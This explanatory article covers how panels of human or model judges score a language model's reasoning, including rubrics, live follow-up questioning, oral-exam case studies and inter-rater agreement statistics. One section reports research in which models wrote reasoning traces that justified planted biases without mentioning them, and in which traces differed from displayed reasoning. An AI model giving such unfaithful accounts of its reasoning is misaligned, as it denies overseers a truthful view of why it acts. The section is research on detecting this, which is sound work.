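# Scoring a model's reasoning live with several human judges: agreement, reliability and cost

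## People as judges of a model's reasoning

In human evaluation of a language model's reasoning, people called *judges* read or hear the model's argument and score how good it is. Evaluators use it for questions that have no answer key, such as whether an objection to a moral theory succeeds. In one version, the model answers a question in front of several judges, who can ask it further questions. Each such sitting is a *session*, and scoring by judges who were present, either during the session or right after it, is *live scoring*. A language model can also do the scoring, and is then called a *model judge*.

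### Questions without an answer key

Grading arithmetic takes no judgement. If a model is asked to multiply 17 by 24, a program can compare its answer with the correct one, 408, and nobody needs to check how the model got there.

Philosophy has no answer key to score a model against. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls its questions *conceptual*, meaning that nobody has realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method would settle it, yet people can make progress by weighing arguments. Strategy and long-range forecasting lack an answer key for other reasons. The right answer to a forecast about 2050 won't be known for more than twenty years, which is too late to grade a model now. A strategic decision does produce a result, but nobody sees what the rejected option would have produced, and a sound plan can fail through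 bad luck.

Cooper and colleagues claim that in philosophy, grading an argument is easier and less contentious than grading its conclusion, especially when the judge knows what the other side has already said. Their example is utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Nobody can look up whether it is true, but a reader can assess an objection to it without taking a side. Suppose Alice defends the theory and Bob replies that it fails when the amounts of good are infinite. If Alice limited her theory to finite cases at the start, Bob's reply is close to irrelevant. Even if she didn't, it is less central than the objection that our intuitions about what is right depend on more than consequences.

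Cooper and colleagues admit they can't give much theoretical justification for the claim. They point instead to philosophy's record. Philosophers have settled few of the big debates, but both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. The claim is weaker when an argument rests on a bare intuition or on a disputed premise, such as the existence of God, because the judge then has to take a position on the conclusion. It also covers only philosophy. Judging a forecast or a strategy by its argument requires the further assumption that people (or models) who argue well are right more often, which is an empirical matter and could be false.

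### Why evaluators are turning to them now

Evaluators could avoid questions without answer keys as long as the questions with them were hard enough. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), an essay from a research group that measures AI progress, argues that this period is over. It says the usual recipe for a reasoning benchmark is obsolete. That recipe was a set of text-only tasks with easily graded answers, which human experts could do within several hours and do better than the models. The essay's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that stayed difficult for models for a long time but is now saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) explains that when a test is saturated, the top systems get nearly identical scores, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

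The Epoch essay proposes giving up at least one ingredient. Evaluators can add images, lengthen the tasks, aim above human ability or accept output that is hard to grade. Only the last option leads towards human judges. Work above human ability can still be graded automatically, as with unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. The essay therefore gives a reason why some evaluators will want judges, but does not show that everyone needs them. It is also an opinion piece from *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's weekly newsletter, whose posts carry their authors' views and not necessarily those of the organisation.

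Its best precedent is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they applied to the human contestants. The grading went so smoothly that few people remarked on how unusual it was. The essay suggests doing the same wherever people already judge each other's work, such as in law reviews, short-story contests and best-paper prizes at conferences. But judges of an argument in ethics would have much less to guide them than the olympiad judges, who had decades of refined marking practice and were grading proofs, which either work or have a gap that one can point to.

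Epoch concedes that the new benchmarks take more time and money, and the rising cost of creating and grading them is also a complaint in the forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

### What the judges see

A model's response to a question can have three parts. The *final answer* is the verdict alone, for example that an argument fails. The *displayed reasoning* is the argument or explanation the model shows its audience to support the verdict. The *reasoning trace* is the text the model generates while working towards an answer.

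An evaluator can learn little about a model's reasoning from its final answer, even with an answer key. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, give the example of a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that saw the phrase "appeal to ignorance" in training can answer correctly without reasoning. They want evaluators to check instead whether the intermediate steps are valid and whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer.

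Judges can always see the final answer and the displayed reasoning, but whether they can see the trace depends on the model's provider. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral return it in full, according to a survey of providers in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, explains that OpenAI withholds the raw text but offers a summary on request. Anthropic hides the text by default on Claude 5 and later models, and developers can likewise request a summary. Even an available trace may be too long to read in the middle of a session. OpenAI's guide gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Twenty thousand tokens is roughly 15,000 English words, which would take a judge about an hour to read.

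Even a judge who reads the full trace can't be sure it gives the model's real reasons. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, cite earlier work in which researchers planted a bias and the models wrote traces that justified the biased answer without mentioning the bias. Their own study compares traces with displayed reasoning. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas and had a model judge classify the type of argument in each text. They could read the trace, or a summary of it, for eight of the models. For each of these, the type of argument in the trace differed from the type in the displayed reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the traces and about 16% of the displayed reasoning, so anyone who reads only the latter will think these models rely more on consequences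 than their traces suggest. The one-fifth figure is rough because a single model judge did all the classifying, and some of the mismatches may come from its own inconsistency.

A panel of judges scores the reasoning that a model displays. A high score means that the model can present a good argument, but it doesn't show whether that argument produced the answer. This may not matter to someone who wants help with an ethical problem, since a good argument is useful wherever it came from. But anyone trying to predict what the model will do next also needs to know whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer.

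### The parts of an evaluation

Any evaluation of this type needs models, questions, judges, a rubric and a scale. Suppose evaluators want to compare Model A with Model B. They write four questions and keep them unpublished so that they can't be in either model's training data. Each question asks whether a short argument in ethics works. Three judges attend both models' sessions and score every answer from 0 to 10.

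One of the questions might use an argument from Cooper and colleagues, though a real panel would need a fresh one. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is supposed to show that one can derive an "ought" from plain facts, and the question would be whether it does.

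The *rubric* is the judges' written instructions on what to score and what each score means. In the example, an answer gets 10 if it finds the flaw and explains it without error, 5 if it raises a significant problem without refuting the argument, and 0 if it does not weaken the argument. A good rubric also covers cases that judges might otherwise disagree about. Cooper and colleagues tell their raters not to credit an appeal to authority as a refutation, so a critique that only reports what most philosophers think scores zero for strength.

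Scales vary a lot. Henselmans and colleagues use three steps (not met, partially met, fully met), while Cooper and colleagues allow any number between 0 and 1. A finer scale can record smaller differences, but only if the judges can perceive them. Cooper and colleagues sometimes found no concrete reason why two raters' scores in the middle of the range differed by almost 0.3, which is nearly three points on the example's scale.

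A score from 0 to 10 is an *absolute* score, which a judge gives to one answer by itself. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses an absolute score from 1 to 5 for how well a response's reasoning supports its recommendation, and instructs the judge to ignore which side the response takes. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge picks the better of two answers. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses this format to compare rival arguments about a moral dilemma. Both papers use models as judges, but people can use either format.

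Suppose Judge 1 gives Model A an 8 and Model B a 6, while Judge 2, who is stricter, gives them a 5 and a 3. Their scores are far apart, but both judges put Model A ahead. Comparing answers in pairs removes the effect of strictness, but it also removes information about how good the answers are, because one of two very bad answers will still win. Cooper and colleagues therefore keep an absolute measure next to their ranking, since a ranking can't show whether a model can write a very strong critique. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from one comparison per question with two models to 45 with ten, if every model is compared with every other.

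Judges can also give one *holistic* score for the whole answer or separate scores for separate qualities. Cooper and colleagues do both. Their raters score a critique on how central its target is, how strongly it attacks that target, how much of what it claims is correct, how clear it is, how much padding it contains and whether it sticks to a single issue. They then add an overall score. Separate scores show why an answer did badly. A single score of 3 out of 10 wouldn't show that an answer was entirely correct but about a detail that doesn't matter. But the raters often couldn't say whether a critique was a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one, so for most purposes Cooper and colleagues multiply the scores for centrality and strength and use only the product. *Consistency Is Not Validity* combines the two formats by requiring its model judge to work through fifteen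 qualities before making one overall choice.

### What can go wrong

The example's evaluators might see either of these sets of scores for the question about Aunt Dahlia. All the numbers are made up.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree: Model A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Judges disagree: Model B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Judges agree: Model A | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.7 |
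| Judges agree: Model B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |

Two models can get equal average scores because the judges disagree. Suppose Judge 1 thinks Model A is clearly better and Judge 2 thinks Model B is. They may have read the rubric differently, or one of them may have missed something. If Judge 2 were replaced by someone who judged like Judge 1, Model A would win easily, so the tie depends on who the judges were and doesn't show that the models are equally good. Statistics such as kappa measure how much more judges agree than they would by chance.

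Judges can also agree on the wrong verdict. Suppose Model A gives a fluent but mistaken objection, that the argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought", and all three judges accept it. The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it is a plain fact that she believes it. The hidden "ought" is in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Model B gives this correct objection in clumsy prose and loses. Averaging the scores can't correct the result, because all the judges made the same mistake and there is no answer key to expose it. Cooper and colleagues show that Claude Opus 4, as a model judge, gave the first-premise objection 0.9 out of 1, while three human experts gave it between 0 and 0.05. Human judges with less training in philosophy, or less time, might be misled as the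 model was.

Scoring also takes a lot of the judges' time. Two models, four questions and three judges make 24 scores. Cooper and colleagues report that their raters needed about 5 to 15 minutes for a short written critique, and at that pace the example takes two to six hours. With the same three judges, ten models and fifty questions would take 125 to 375 hours, not counting follow-up questions to the models. A developer who wants to compare new versions of a model every week could not use this method, even if the scores were perfect.

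## What live judging adds to judging a finished answer

The evaluators in the Aunt Dahlia example could have sent both models' answers to the three judges to read and score at home. A live session is harder to arrange, so it needs to give the judges something that the written answers don't.

### Four properties in one word

"Live" can mean that the question is new to the model, that the judges see the reasoning as the model produces it, that they can ask follow-up questions, or that they give their final scores before they've had time to reread or reconsider. An evaluation can have most of these features without the others.

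Evaluators can ask a new question without a live audience, as those in the example did by keeping their questions unpublished. Graders can also watch reasoning unfold without being present. McMaster University's *A scalable asynchronous interview format for oral exams* describes a format in which students record their spoken answers with no examiner present. A grader can pause or replay a recording, which isn't possible in a live exam. Judges can also score a finished essay on the spot if the evaluator collects their scores after ten minutes.

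Follow-up questions need a live exchange because they depend on the answer just given, but the person asking doesn't have to be the person scoring, and the scoring can happen later. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) presents a simulated viva, the oral examination in which a student defends written work. A language model reads the student's submission, asks questions about it and judges whether the student is likely to have written it. A human then makes a judgement from the transcript after the questioning has ended.

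Judges learn less from watching a model reason live than from watching a person do so. A student thinking aloud shows the examiner hesitations and false starts, and the examiner can see that nobody is helping. A model that writes a reasoning trace has usually done much of its work before the displayed reasoning begins, so watching the text appear word by word adds little. A complete log of the model's inputs and outputs is also better evidence of whether it had outside help than the judges' presence is.

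### Written proposals

Several people have written rules for a panel that judges a machine's conversation or philosophy. None of the designs below has judges score a model's reasoning live, but each includes some of what that would require.

The most detailed rules come from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil bet that by the end of 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules under which three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text chat. Each interview lasts two hours, so each judge spends eight hours interviewing and the panel spends 24. A full test has at least three such trials, which take at least 72 hours of judges' time.

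After the interviews, each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must fool at least two of the three judges, and its median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.

The wager has all four live properties, but its judges score how human the candidates seem, and candidates are allowed to invent their life histories. A computer could lose by reasoning too well, or win with dull but convincingly human small talk. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked forecasters on Metaculus whether a computer will pass the wager's test in time, and they have put the chance at 85%. Even if they are right, a win for Kurzweil will be weak evidence about how well the computer argues.

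In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who built early expert systems, proposes a version of the Turing test that focuses on the quality of reasoning. The test covers three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a member of the US National Academies questions two hidden players, a fellow member and a computer. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one would with a colleague, then has to identify the computer. The computer meets the challenge if the judge in at least one field can't reliably tell the players apart.

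The questions in this design are about reasoning, but the judge still only has to identify the computer. Feigenbaum notes that a computer far above human level would offer theories that no human had reached, so it would be easy to spot and would fail the test. He leaves the number of rounds open, but a very short test favours the machine. A judge who guesses at random has a one in sixteen chance of being right in all of four rounds, so even a perfect score over four rounds isn't enough to show, at the usual 5% threshold, that the judge can tell the difference.

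Jacob Pfau's version is about philosophy and has no conversation. *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, his question on the prediction market Manifold, describes a test with three judges who have studied philosophy. Each judge reads four summaries of under a page. Three describe ideas from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the judge doesn't know, and one describes an original idea from an AI. The judge ranks the ideas by how impressive each would be if a peer had come up with it. The AI passes with that judge if its idea isn't ranked last, and it passes overall if two of the three judges pass it.

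This does score philosophical work, but nobody questions the AI, and the judges never see it reason. The pass mark is also low. Judges who couldn't tell good philosophy from bad and ranked the ideas at random would each put the AI's idea last only a quarter of the time, so the AI would get the two passes it needs from the three judges about 84% of the time. One of the market's traders made a related calculation and warned the others how much luck the procedure involved. Another objected that Pfau could help the AI by picking uninspiring entries from the encyclopedia, so Pfau changed the rules to have each judge choose and summarise the entries for the next judge.

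Two more recent designs also have no live judging. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are running the *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), which offers $11,000 in prizes for essays that are mainly AI-generated. A committee of philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, will judge the finished essays. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce results at the end of January.

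In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers would grade models on how well they reason, whether or not the philosophers agree with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to improve the models, which would then grade the next generation. Of these designs, this one's scoring comes closest to what a panel on reasoning would need, but it has no live session and no rules for questioning.

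### Live questioning in practice

In the best-documented working case, the roles are reversed and models grade people. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes the final exam of an undergraduate course on managing AI products at New York University. A voice agent questioned 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026, first about their own projects and then about a case from the course. The exams averaged 22 minutes in the first group and 30 in the second.

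Three model judges, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, then read each transcript. They scored it from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including how well the student framed the problem and answered under pressure, and supported every score with quotes from the transcript. Each model judge then read the scores and evidence from the other two and revised its own. A final model, which Ipeirotis and Rizakos call the chair, turned the results into a grade out of 20.

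In the autumn group, all three model judges gave the same score for a quality 29% of the time before they saw each other's work and 74% of the time afterwards. In spring the figures were 49% and 86%. The later figures don't measure independent agreement, since each model judge had read the others' scores. Some differences remained even after discussion. In autumn, Gemini's scores were at first 3.3 points out of 20 higher than Claude's, and they were still about 1.1 points higher after revision.

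Ipeirotis and Rizakos call their work a field report and don't claim it is a controlled study. The method has since spread. According to NYU Stern, the business school where they built the system, more than 1,000 students have now taken one of these exams, and instructors review and adjust the proposed grades before students see them.

In medicine, the examinee is sometimes a model. Google tested AMIE, its conversational medical AI, in consultations with actors who played patients, and several specialists rated the consultations, so the people scoring the model were not the people talking to it. But a consultation differs from most interrogations because the doctor asks most of the questions, and the patient rarely makes the doctor defend each step of an argument.

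*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE with real patients instead of actors. The patients had urgent concerns and were seen at an academic primary care practice. AMIE took their histories by text chat and suggested possible diagnoses. Its lists of diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the primary care doctors, although it had no access to the patients' electronic records. Its diagnostic accuracy was also high when the researchers checked its suggestions against final diagnoses based on tests. A panel judging ethics has no comparable set of correct answers to check against, even later.

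The table compares the main designs. The second column shows whether the human or model judges are present while the answers appear.

| Design | New questions | Scorers present | Follow-ups | Scored on the spot | What they score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | How human the candidate seems |
| Feigenbaum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Which player is the computer |
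| Pfau | No | No | No | No | How impressive an idea is |
| *AI Philosophy Competition* | No | No | No | No | Finished essays |
| Ipeirotis and Rizakos | Yes | No | Yes | No | Students' answers, on five qualities |

### Memorised and polished answers

The case for a live panel rests on four premises. The first two are that a finished answer may be good because of memory or polish, and that follow-up questions reveal what the answer doesn't show. The other two are that judges can assess reasoning at the speed of a conversation, and that a few sessions are enough to predict how the model will do elsewhere.

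The first premise is well supported for students. Ipeirotis and Rizakos started their exams because students were handing in thoughtful, well-argued project analyses but, when questioned in class, often couldn't explain a single decision in them. They give no count, but say the gap was too consistent to be explained by nerves.

The nearest thing a model has to a ghostwriter is a person who picks its best work. If a model writes a good essay one time in ten, someone who generates twenty and can recognise a good one has an 88% chance of having at least one to submit. Pfau planned to curate the AI's ideas to give them the best chance of success, and the *AI Philosophy Competition* allows some human guidance, which entrants must describe in a report on their methods. Both are reasonable ways to find out what a model can produce with skilled help, but they tell us less about what it produces when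 a user asks it something once.

An evaluator can fix this without a panel by asking the model a new question and keeping its first answer. So the premise is true, but it supports using new questions and a controlled run rather than live judging, since judges can score the result a week later.

New questions have to be unpredictable, but a language model told to choose at random may not do so. In the autumn exams at New York University, the voice agent was told to pick one of eight cases at random. Over the first six days it picked the same case, about the property company Zillow, in six exams out of seven. When Ipeirotis and Rizakos removed that case, the agent picked another one in 14 of the next 22 exams. With so much repetition, students could have warned each other which case to expect. For the spring exams the researchers drew the case with ordinary code, and no case came up in more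 than 22% of them. An evaluator who has a language model choose or write a panel's questions should expect similar repetition.

New questions also help only to a limited extent in philosophy, because a model can answer a question it has never seen with an objection it has seen hundreds of times. Someone who has read that arguments from "is" to "ought" usually hide an "ought" in a premise can say so about the Aunt Dahlia example without checking which premise contains it. The answer sounds the same whether or not the model worked it out, which is the best reason to ask it a follow-up question.

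### Follow-up questions

Model A wrongly located the hidden "ought" in the first premise, which only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A judge could ask, "Would that premise still be true if she were wrong about everything?" It would, because she would still hold the belief. A model that had followed the argument should then withdraw the objection, since the premise commits nobody to anything, whereas a model repeating a stock phrase might defend it.

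But the question also contains a hint. If Model A now replies that the problem must be in the second premise, it may have understood the argument all along and made a slip, or it may have taken the answer from the judge. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, faced this problem in text-based exams for students. They split the examiner into two models. One talks to the student but receives only guidance on what to ask next. The other, hidden from the student, has the goals and the rubric and decides when to follow up. When they reviewed the transcripts, they found they still needed to make sure the grading credited only ideas that came from the student.

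A human judge who knows the flaw and also asks the questions is in the position that Challen and Zilles tried to avoid. A panel can copy part of their solution by having one person ask the questions while the others score and give no credit for points the questioner raised first. That rule will still be hard to apply because people in a good philosophical discussion build on each other's points, and judges may need a transcript to work out who contributed what.

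The questions can also be flawed. In the autumn exams at New York University, 31% of the agent's question turns contained two or more questions. The model judges were told to grade only the parts that the student had answered. A program that caught these turns and made the agent try again helped cut the rate to 11% in spring. When students asked the agent to repeat a question, it tended to reword it, which sometimes changed the meaning. Human judges can make both mistakes too, without a program to catch them.

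Adaptive questions also make scores harder to compare. If Model A gets three hard follow-ups and Model B gets two easy ones, a one-point difference in their scores could come from the questions. Some students in the spring group called this unfair and wanted everyone to get equally hard questions.

Among students who answered a survey, 70% in autumn and 66% in spring agreed that the exam had tested their actual understanding. Ipeirotis and Rizakos note that this is a perception, not a measure of validity. Their report compares one group of students with another, not exams with and without follow-ups, so it can't show how much the questioning changed the grades or whether it exposed enough gaps to be worth this trouble.

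A panel could test whether follow-up questions add anything with little extra work. Judges would fix one score after the model's first answer and a second after the follow-ups. If the models rank in the same order on both scores, session after session, the follow-ups add little to the comparison. If the order changes, the evaluators can check the transcripts to see whether the questions exposed a gap in a model's reasoning or gave the answer away.

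The judges should also challenge answers they think are right. A model may abandon a correct answer just because someone objected, and a panel that only questions weak answers will never see this. Such a panel may well give the model credit for accepting correction gracefully.

### Speed

The obvious objection to live judging is that reasoning traces are long. At 240 words a minute, a judge needs about 42 minutes to read a 10,000-word trace. Adding judges doesn't shorten this, because each of them has to read the whole trace. Four questions with traces of that length would take nearly three hours of reading per model, not counting follow-up questions.

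The objection rules out scoring full traces live, at least at that length. It is much weaker against displayed reasoning, because a 600-word answer takes two and a half minutes to read at the same speed, or four minutes to hear at 150 words a minute.

Assessing an argument takes longer than reading it. Cooper and colleagues' raters needed several minutes for one short critique, even with the text in front of them. Oral exams move much faster. Those at New York University averaged 58 messages in 22 minutes in autumn and 84 in 30 minutes in spring, or roughly one message every 22 seconds. Anyone scoring five qualities live would have to weigh each reply against the rubric, remember the earlier ones and, if they were also the questioner, think of what to ask next. The model judges in those exams worked from the whole transcript, so they didn't have to keep up with the conversation.

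An episode from the same study suggests that quick judgement might miss faults in an answer. The course instructor independently graded the autumn exams from an overall impression, and the grades were close to those from Gemini, the most generous of the three model judges. After reading the passages that the stricter model judges had quoted to justify their deductions, the instructor accepted most of the lower scores. The instructor may have noticed real faults on this closer reading. But the instructor also had a reason to be lenient, knowing that the course had covered some topics badly, and may have found the model judges persuasive. Ipeirotis and Rizakos describe the comparison as informal.

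The same worry applies to an assumption behind the escalating ladder. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, and that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's philosophy is very good than to match it. That is plausible, but people usually judge Parfit's work by reading it, often more than once, so it doesn't follow that they could recognise its quality while listening to him talk.

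Judges can avoid much of the time pressure when the examinee is a model. A student left waiting for ten minutes will get nervous or use the time to think of a better answer. A chat model ordinarily does nothing between messages, so the judges can stop after each reply, reread it, take notes and write a careful follow-up. They could even spread one conversation over several days. They would lose only the pace, and could still ask new questions and follow up on the replies.

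Scoring on the spot is the property of live judging with the weakest case. It saves time. It also gives evaluators a score from each judge before the judges have talked to each other, but judges can also score independently after rereading a transcript if evaluators keep them apart until they've finished. An evaluator who still wants live scores can check them by asking the same judges to score the transcript again a week later, without seeing their earlier scores. If the later scores are often lower, or put the models in a different order, the judges were missing things when they scored live.

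### From a few sessions to other questions

A panel's scores for one argument are useful if they help predict how the model will reason about other questions. The premise that they do has less direct evidence than any of the others.

In the autumn exam, students averaged 3.39 out of 4 on framing a problem and 1.94 on designing experiments, so the class would have looked strong or weak depending on which topic an exam covered. The instructors concluded that they had spent too little time on experiments, and after they changed the course, the next group averaged 2.70 on experiments. Because these are class averages, they don't show whether the students who did best on one topic also did best on the other. Someone comparing two models would need to know that.

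Models' performance may be just as uneven across areas of philosophy. In *AI Philosophy Competition*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, Brian Leiter describes the competition's judges as good but leaning towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. If he is right, a prize for an essay in formal epistemology, which studies belief with tools such as probability theory, would be poor evidence of how a model handles a dispute in ethics. Feigenbaum's pass mark has the same weakness, since a computer can meet the challenge in molecular biology while failing in the other two fields.

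Of these cases, AMIE comes closest to testing the premise, because researchers tried it on real patients in a clinic after it had done well in staged consultations with actors. Its performance seems to have held up, but both settings involved the same kind of task, and success in one clinic is weak evidence about medicine in general, let alone about subjects that never produce a test result.

An evaluator can ask a model the same question ten times in fresh conversations, which isn't possible with a student, who would remember the earlier attempts. If the scores range from 3 to 9, a single session doesn't predict much, and the evaluator can learn this without writing a new question. Repeating a question can't show whether the model would do as well on a different one. That takes more questions, and the number needed depends on how much the model's scores vary between them.

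## Measuring agreement between judges

The judges in the Aunt Dahlia example scored answers from 0 to 10, but agreement is easiest to measure on yes-or-no verdicts. If two judges mark each of 50 answers sound or unsound and give the same verdict on 42, their *percent agreement* is 84%. Some of that agreement may be due to chance, because two people who marked the answers without reading them would also agree on some.

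How often judges would agree by chance depends on how often they use each verdict. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a panel that judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. Reviewers who tossed coins would agree on 50%, but reviewers who each called a random 80% of cases appropriate would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). To tell whether the panel agreed more often than chance would predict, we would need to know how often its members called a case appropriate.

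With three judges, an evaluator can report either the share of answers on which all three agree or the average agreement across the three pairs of judges. The first figure is never higher than the second, so the evaluator needs to state which one they are reporting.

### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen's *kappa*, from 1960, corrects percent agreement for chance. Let p be the share of answers on which they agree, and pₑ the share on which they would agree if each gave the same number of "sound" verdicts as before but handed them out at random. Then

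κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. The table gives kappa for two sets of 50 answers. Both judges call 44 answers sound in the first set and 25 in the second.

| | Lopsided verdicts | Even verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both say sound | 40 | 21 |
| Only Judge 1 says sound | 4 | 4 |
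| Only Judge 2 says sound | 4 | 4 |
| Both say unsound | 2 | 21 |
| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78.9% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.68 |

In the lopsided set each judge calls 88% of answers sound, so chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.789. The judges beat that by about 5 percentage points out of a possible 21, which gives a kappa of 0.24. In the even set they beat chance by 34 points out of a possible 50.

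The judges disagreed about eight answers in each set, but those eight matter more when unsound verdicts are rare. In the lopsided set, ten answers received an unsound verdict from at least one judge, and the judges agreed on only two of those. Someone who marked every answer in that set sound without reading any would match Judge 2 on 44 answers, more than Judge 1 did. Doing the same in the even set would match Judge 2 on only 25.

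It doesn't follow that the judges of the lopsided set are worse at their job. The University of York notes include a derivation that shows why. Suppose each judge is right with probability q, whether or not the answer is sound, and the two make their mistakes independently. If a share s of the answers really is sound, then

κ = s(1 − s) / [s(1 − s) + q(1 − q)/(1 − 2q)²]

If two judges are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently, they will agree on 82% of answers, whatever share of the answers is sound. But their kappa will be 0.64 if half the answers are sound, 0.39 if 90% are and 0.25 if 95% are, even though the judges are equally skilled in all three cases.

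A low kappa on a lopsided set is better read as a lack of evidence, because six unsound verdicts from each judge are too few to show much about whether the judges recognise unsound arguments. Some researchers instead treat it as a defect of kappa. Adding more bad answers to the set would provide better evidence, but it would also raise kappa, so the new figure wouldn't apply to the original mix. Evaluators should therefore publish the four counts alongside kappa in a small table.

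### Graded scores and larger panels

Cohen's original kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a scale from 0 to 10, a 7 against an 8 would count as much as a 0 against a 10. *Weighted kappa* gives each disagreement a weight that grows with its size:

weighted κ = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Linear weights grow with the number of steps between the two scores. Quadratic weights grow with the square of that number, so a gap of three steps counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

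The choice of weights and categories can change kappa a lot. In another University of York example, a family doctor and a health visitor each rated the physical health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Kappa was 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. Merging "poor" with "fair" and "good" with "excellent" raised the unweighted kappa to 0.31. Evaluators should fix the weights and categories before seeing the scores, because otherwise they could pick whichever gave the highest kappa. Cohen wanted a committee of experts to set the weights, but the York notes suggest that most people use their software's default.

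Both versions of Cohen's kappa compare two judges. *Fleiss' kappa* (1971) gives one figure for a panel of any size. For each answer, the evaluator calculates the share of pairs of judges who agree. If two judges call an answer sound and one calls it unsound, one pair out of three agrees. The average of these shares replaces p in Cohen's formula. For pₑ, the evaluator pools everyone's verdicts, squares the share in each category and adds up the squares. The formula doesn't depend on who gave which verdict, so different answers can have different judges. It also doesn't depend on how far apart two categories are, so it suits unordered labels better than scores.

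*Krippendorff's alpha* can take account of distance, and it doesn't need a score from every judge for every answer:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores of the same answer and Dₑ is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference. An alpha of 0.8 means that Dₒ is a fifth of Dₑ. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes alpha as the default for messy data from many annotators. A panel whose judges sometimes miss a session produces such data.

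### Same order, different scores

Suppose five models, V to Z, answer the same question and three judges score them.

| | V | W | X | Y | Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Judge 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Judge 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

*Rank correlation* measures whether two judges put the models in the same order. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

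ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between the ranks that the two judges give a model. It is 1 for Judges 1 and 2, who order the models identically although Judge 2 scores every one of them two points lower. For Judges 1 and 3, who swap two pairs of neighbours, it is 0.8. Yet Judge 3 is never more than one point from Judge 1. Alpha reverses the verdict, with 0.40 for Judges 1 and 2 and 0.82 for Judges 1 and 3.

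Which figure to use depends on what the scores are for. Judge 2's strictness doesn't matter for ranking models that both judges score. But if a developer will release any model that scores at least 6, Judge 1 would pass four of the five models and Judge 2 only two.

Strictness also matters in a comparison if different judges score the models. If only Judge 1 scores Model X and only Judge 2 scores Model Z, both models get a 7 and appear equal, even though both judges would score Z two points higher than X.

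The *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC, has separate versions for these two uses. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the models. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, split the variation into three parts. Call them M for differences between models, J for differences in how strict the judges are, and E for everything else, such as one judge's liking for one model's style. For a single judge's score,

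consistency ICC = M / (M + E)

absolute-agreement ICC = M / (M + J + E)

For Judges 1 and 2, M is 2.5, J is 2 and E is 0, so the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.56. Judges 1 and 3 are equally strict on average, and both ICCs are about 0.8. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend always calculating both. If the consistency ICC is clearly higher, some judges are systematically stricter than others, and readers need to see both numbers.

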